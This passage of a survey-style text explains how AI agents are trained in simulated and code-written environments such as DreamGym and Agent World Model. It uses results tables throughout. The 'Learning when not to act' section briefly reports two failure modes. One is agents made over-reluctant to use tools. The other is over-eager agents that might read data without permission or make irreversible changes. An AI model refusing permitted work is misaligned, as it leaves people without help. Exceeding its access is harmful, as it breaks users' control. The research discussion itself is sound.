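Widening the ranges also cannot produce effects that the simulator's equations leave out. Cha and colleagues show that changing any setting is equivalent to adding forces at the robot's joints, and that the equations limit which forces this can produce. They therefore generated the forces with a small neural network, giving it new random weights in every episode. In one physical test, the robot had modified feet and extra batteries and had to walk on a soft gym mat. All the policies trained with ordinary randomisation collapsed, while those trained with the random forces walked stably. The random networks contained no measurements of the mat or the feet, so their benefit came from stopping the policy from relying on details of the simulator.

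### Language models as simulators

A language model can serve as the simulator for an agent that shops or fills in forms. In *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) built such a system, DreamGym, by fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on recordings of agents using real test environments. When an agent in training clicks a button, the model reasons about the click and describes the page that should follow. At the end of the episode, it labels the attempt a success or a failure.

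The table gives average success rates for three small language models after reinforcement learning with GRPO, a common algorithm. WebShop tests online shopping, ALFWorld tests household tasks, and WebArena tests the use of realistic websites.

| Where the agent practised | Real steps | WebShop | ALFWorld | WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real environment | 80,000 | 64.4% | 72.0% | 6.5% |
| DreamGym | 0 | 63.8% | 66.5% | 11.7% |
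| DreamGym, then real environment | 5,000 | 72.5% | 74.4% | 11.6% |

Compared with agents trained in the real environments, agents trained only in DreamGym did about as well in WebShop, worse in ALFWorld and better in WebArena. However, WebArena is poorly suited to reinforcement learning because developers can't easily reset it or run many copies. The paper's text gives success rates above 30% in WebArena, but its results table shows 9% to 15%.

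"Zero real steps" also refers only to the agent's own practice. The simulator was trained on real recordings, so the system as a whole was not closed. An agent trained on shopping transferred fairly well to other websites, but performance dropped sharply when agents moved from websites to household tasks.

The quality of the simulator also matters. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes 4,000 simulated environments for training agents. Agents improved only marginally when the simulator was a general-purpose language model, but much more when it was a model trained specifically to predict how environments respond.

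### Environments written as code

A language model can instead write an environment as a program that then runs without the model. The program stores every order and balance in a database, so a refund issued early in an episode is still on record later. In *Agent World Model* (2026), GPT-5 wrote 1,000 such environments from a starting list of 100 scenario names. On average, each had about 2,000 lines of code and 35 tools for the agent.

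The team trained three models with 4 to 14 billion weights on 526 of these environments. For comparison, it trained others on the same tasks and tools but had GPT-5 make up the tools' responses. In separate experiments, the team changed how it judged an agent's success in the code-based environments. The table shows scores averaged across the three model sizes on tests of calling software functions (BFCLv3), customer service (τ²-bench) and work with real online services (MCP-Universe).

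| Training | BFCLv3 | τ²-bench | MCP-Universe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.7 | 26.3 | 7.1 |
| GPT-5 simulates the environment | 58.6 | 25.5 | 7.6 |
| Code, model judges from the transcript alone | 57.6 | 24.4 | 9.3 |
| Code, program checks the database | 60.2 | 24.7 | 6.7 |
| Code, model judges with the database changes | 66.9 | 31.7 | 10.1 |

With the best judging method, code beat simulation at every model size on all three tests. But when a language model judged success from the transcript alone, code had no clear advantage, so consistent responses were not enough. The database seems to help mainly by giving a judge reliable evidence of what happened. This fits the survey by Chen and colleagues, where stronger checks go with stronger self-improvement. A program alone was a weak judge here because it could mistake a fault in the environment for a mistake by the agent.

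Most of the improvement also came on easier problems. The 8-billion-parameter model gained 26.7 points on the BFCLv3 tasks that needed the fewest tool calls and 1.1 points on those that needed the most.

### More environments or more tasks

The same team varied the number of environments. Training on ten left the 4-billion-weight model much worse than it was before training, while a hundred brought substantial gains and 526 brought larger ones. But each environment had at most ten tasks, so ten environments offered at most a hundred. A full training run draws about 6,100 tasks, so each of those hundred would be used more than 60 times on average. With 526 environments and 3,315 tasks, each task is used fewer than two times on average. The damage could therefore come from repeated tasks as much as from too few sets of rules.

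*GUI-GENESIS* (2026) reports that agents improved steadily as the number of generated apps rose from 240 to 969. Its test apps were also generated, using the instructions in an evaluation set, so the result doesn't show how well the agents would do in apps from another source.

A better test keeps the amount of training fixed. In *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis*, Szot, Abnar and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 64 apps with 10,472 functions in total. Each task has an instruction, a starting database, a program that tests for success, and a solution. A filter keeps a task only if the test fails at the start and passes after the solution runs. A strong model then attempted the tasks, and the team fine-tuned smaller models on its successful attempts. This is distillation, not self-improvement, but it allowed the team to train 849 models on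 different mixtures.

For a model with 9 billion weights, the best mix of training tasks depended on how many there were. With 64 to 512 tasks, training worked best when they came from only eight apps. From 4,096 tasks upwards, 64 apps were clearly best. The tasks had not used up what the eight apps offered, since even 1,024 tasks per app typically used only about half of an app's functions. Another comparison kept the instruction the same and varied the starting database. One database per instruction was best for small training sets, and four were best beyond 4,096 examples.

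Szot and colleagues fitted a formula to the scores, separately for each size of model:

$$\sigma\left(c_0 + c_A\log_2(A\,S\,D)\right)\;\sigma\left(b_0 + b_T\log_2 T\right)^{\nu}$$

Here $A$ is the number of apps, $S$ the number of starting databases per instruction, $D$ the amount of irrelevant data in each database, and $T$ the number of instructions per app. The function $\sigma$ rises from 0 to 1, and the training results determine the other constants. Adding instructions can only bring the second factor closer to 1, so the first factor sets a ceiling that only more apps, more databases or more irrelevant data can raise. On the largest training runs, which were kept out of the fit, the average error was 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.17 for a formula based only on the number of tasks. Neither test went beyond 64 apps, so it remains uncertain how long the ceiling keeps rising.

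The team then compared two recipes with 32,768 training tasks each. The narrower one used 32 apps and a different instruction for every task. The broader one used 64 apps and only 8,192 instructions, each with four starting databases. The last column of the table gives scores on four new apps from the same generator.

| Model and training | AppWorld | BFCLv3 | New apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion weights, untrained | 14.7% | 27.3% | 0.3% |
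| Narrower recipe | 38.4% | 44.9% | 51.3% |
| Broader recipe | 45.0% | 48.8% | 56.0% |
| 27 billion weights, untrained | 61.5% | 54.4% | 20.0% |
| Narrower recipe | 73.8% | 59.6% | 64.0% |
| Broader recipe | 74.1% | 61.5% | 68.0% |

The broader recipe did better in every comparison, although it put more irrelevant data in the databases, which may explain part of its lead. On AppWorld, a test of everyday phone apps, the lead was 6.6 points for the smaller model but only 0.3 for the larger one. On a fourth test, built around detailed personal information, both recipes left the larger model slightly below its untrained score of 80.2%. A capable model may already know much of what it could learn from generated apps.

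*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, likewise concludes that gains from adding environments soon level off if the environments aren't diverse.

### Rare events

A simulator can also produce dangerous situations far more often than they happen in real life. If a child ran into the road on one in 10,000 journeys, a self-driving car would need a great deal of real driving to practise for this, but a simulator could make it happen on half of all simulated journeys.

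The altered frequency can mislead the car. Suppose a blurred shape is 50 times as likely to appear on a journey with a child in the road as on one without. When the shape appeared, there would be a child in the road only about 0.5% of the time on real journeys but 98% of the time in the simulator, so the car might learn to brake hard at shadows. Dreaming Learning has a similar drawback, because it preserves rare outcomes by making them too common.

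Developers can correct for this by weighting each simulated journey according to how often that kind of journey happens in reality. In this example, a journey with a child would count 1/5,000 as much as it does unweighted, and an ordinary journey about twice as much. Some extra caution may still be worth keeping, since missing a child is far worse than braking for a shadow. But developers have to get the true frequency from outside the simulator, and weighting cannot add a danger that they left out.

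### Learning when not to act

Omissions from a set of training scenarios can also affect an agent's behaviour. BFCLv3 includes problems that test whether a model resists making unsupported tool calls. In *Agent World Model*, training lowered an 8-billion-parameter model's score on these problems from 76.4 to 70.8, while raising its score in one category of ordinary tool calls from 59.6 to 80.4. The paper suggests that the score fell because the reward encouraged tool use and penalised refusals, and the scenarios included no cases where refusing was right.

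The team also tested a model trained on the 191 environments of *EnvScaler* (2026), with the opposite result. Its score for resisting unsupported calls rose to 90.3, but its score on ordinary calls fell to 33.7. Perhaps the EnvScaler environments made the model too reluctant to use tools, and the Agent World Model environments made it too ready. The pattern depends on the model. In the 14-billion-weight version, training on the Agent World Model environments raised the score on ordinary calls from 69.5 to 81.5 and barely changed the score for resisting unsupported calls, from 77.9 to 78.4.

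The Agent World Model scenarios also begin after the user has logged in, so agents get no direct practice in respecting access controls. The paper warns that an over-eager agent could read data without permission or make irreversible changes. To address this, training would need situations in which the correct action is to stop or ask for permission, and a reward for taking it. Adding more simulated shops and banks built the same way would not fix the problem.

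### Environments that change with the agent

An agent learns less from a fixed set of tasks as it masters them, so some systems generate new ones during training. Like SPICE, DreamGym gives the highest value to tasks that the agent solves about half the time. It then writes variations on them. Removing this step lowered the success rate from 63.9% to 57.3% in WebShop and from 13.3% to 7.3% in WebArena. Zhaorun Chen and colleagues attribute the drop to the practice tasks becoming repetitive and too easy.

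GenEnv, which *ASTRA* (2026) describes briefly, also adjusts task difficulty to match the agent's changing ability. But suitable difficulty doesn't guarantee novelty. A task that the agent solves half the time is still rated just as highly if the generator changes only the customer's name and the colour of the mug. In R-Zero's self-play, the proposer likewise kept finding suitably difficult questions by repeating old ones. DreamGym's test measured success rates and did not show whether later tasks still differed from earlier ones.

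The Agent World Model collection shows that a fixed generator can keep producing new settings for some time. As the collection grew to 1,000 environments, the average difference between their descriptions stayed level and the number of topics kept rising. The team found no duplicate functions across environments, but an agent can still learn the same thing from two shops with different code, as with the nurse's and barista's maths problems. The team suggests letting trained agents help write new environments. This would let the generator improve with the agent, but any narrowing in the agent could then spread to the generator.

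### Blind spots in generated worlds

If a language model writes the scenarios, they may omit whatever it tends to overlook. Running them as code partly solves this problem. The model specifies the tools, the rules and the customers' requests, and the program computes the consequences. These can differ from what the model would have predicted, even though running the program adds no information about the world.

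A program can also explore more evenly than a model. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) describes AutoWebWorld, which represents websites as finite state machines, or lists of possible states and the actions that connect them. A checkout page with ten yes-or-no settings has 1,024 states. A model asked for test cases might repeat a few familiar ones, but a program can go through them all, including an expired card on a gift order to another country. However, if the model left refunds out of the state machine, the program won't test them.

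The simulator's code can fail on unusual inputs. GPT-5.1 found bugs in 74% of a sample of 100 Agent World Model environments. The researchers inspected the environments by hand and attributed 44% of the bugs to unusual inputs that the code didn't handle. Only about 4% of training attempts ran into an environment error, so most of the bugs rarely affected training. But developers use off-distribution scenarios to produce unusual inputs, which the simulator handles least reliably.

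A plausible but wrong rule is harder to detect than a crash, because the same model may write the rule, the solution and the test. In the apps from Szot and colleagues, a solution that follows a mistaken refund policy would pass a test based on the same mistake. The filter can reject tasks that are impossible or already complete, but it can't detect a mistake shared by the rule, the solution and the test.

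People supplied some outside variety in both projects, through the list of 100 scenario names and a hand-written set of eight app categories. Using a different author model might expose other omissions, but the available comparison doesn't show whether GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3.5 left out the same things. It shows that the three models produced environments with similar average differences in their descriptions.

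Real interaction can expose errors shared by the model, its code and its tests. In DreamGym, 5,000 real steps after simulated practice raised average success by 8.7 points in WebShop and 7.9 in ALFWorld, but brought no gain in WebArena. The main comparison doesn't include agents trained only on those 5,000 steps, so we can't tell from it how much the simulated practice contributed to the final scores.
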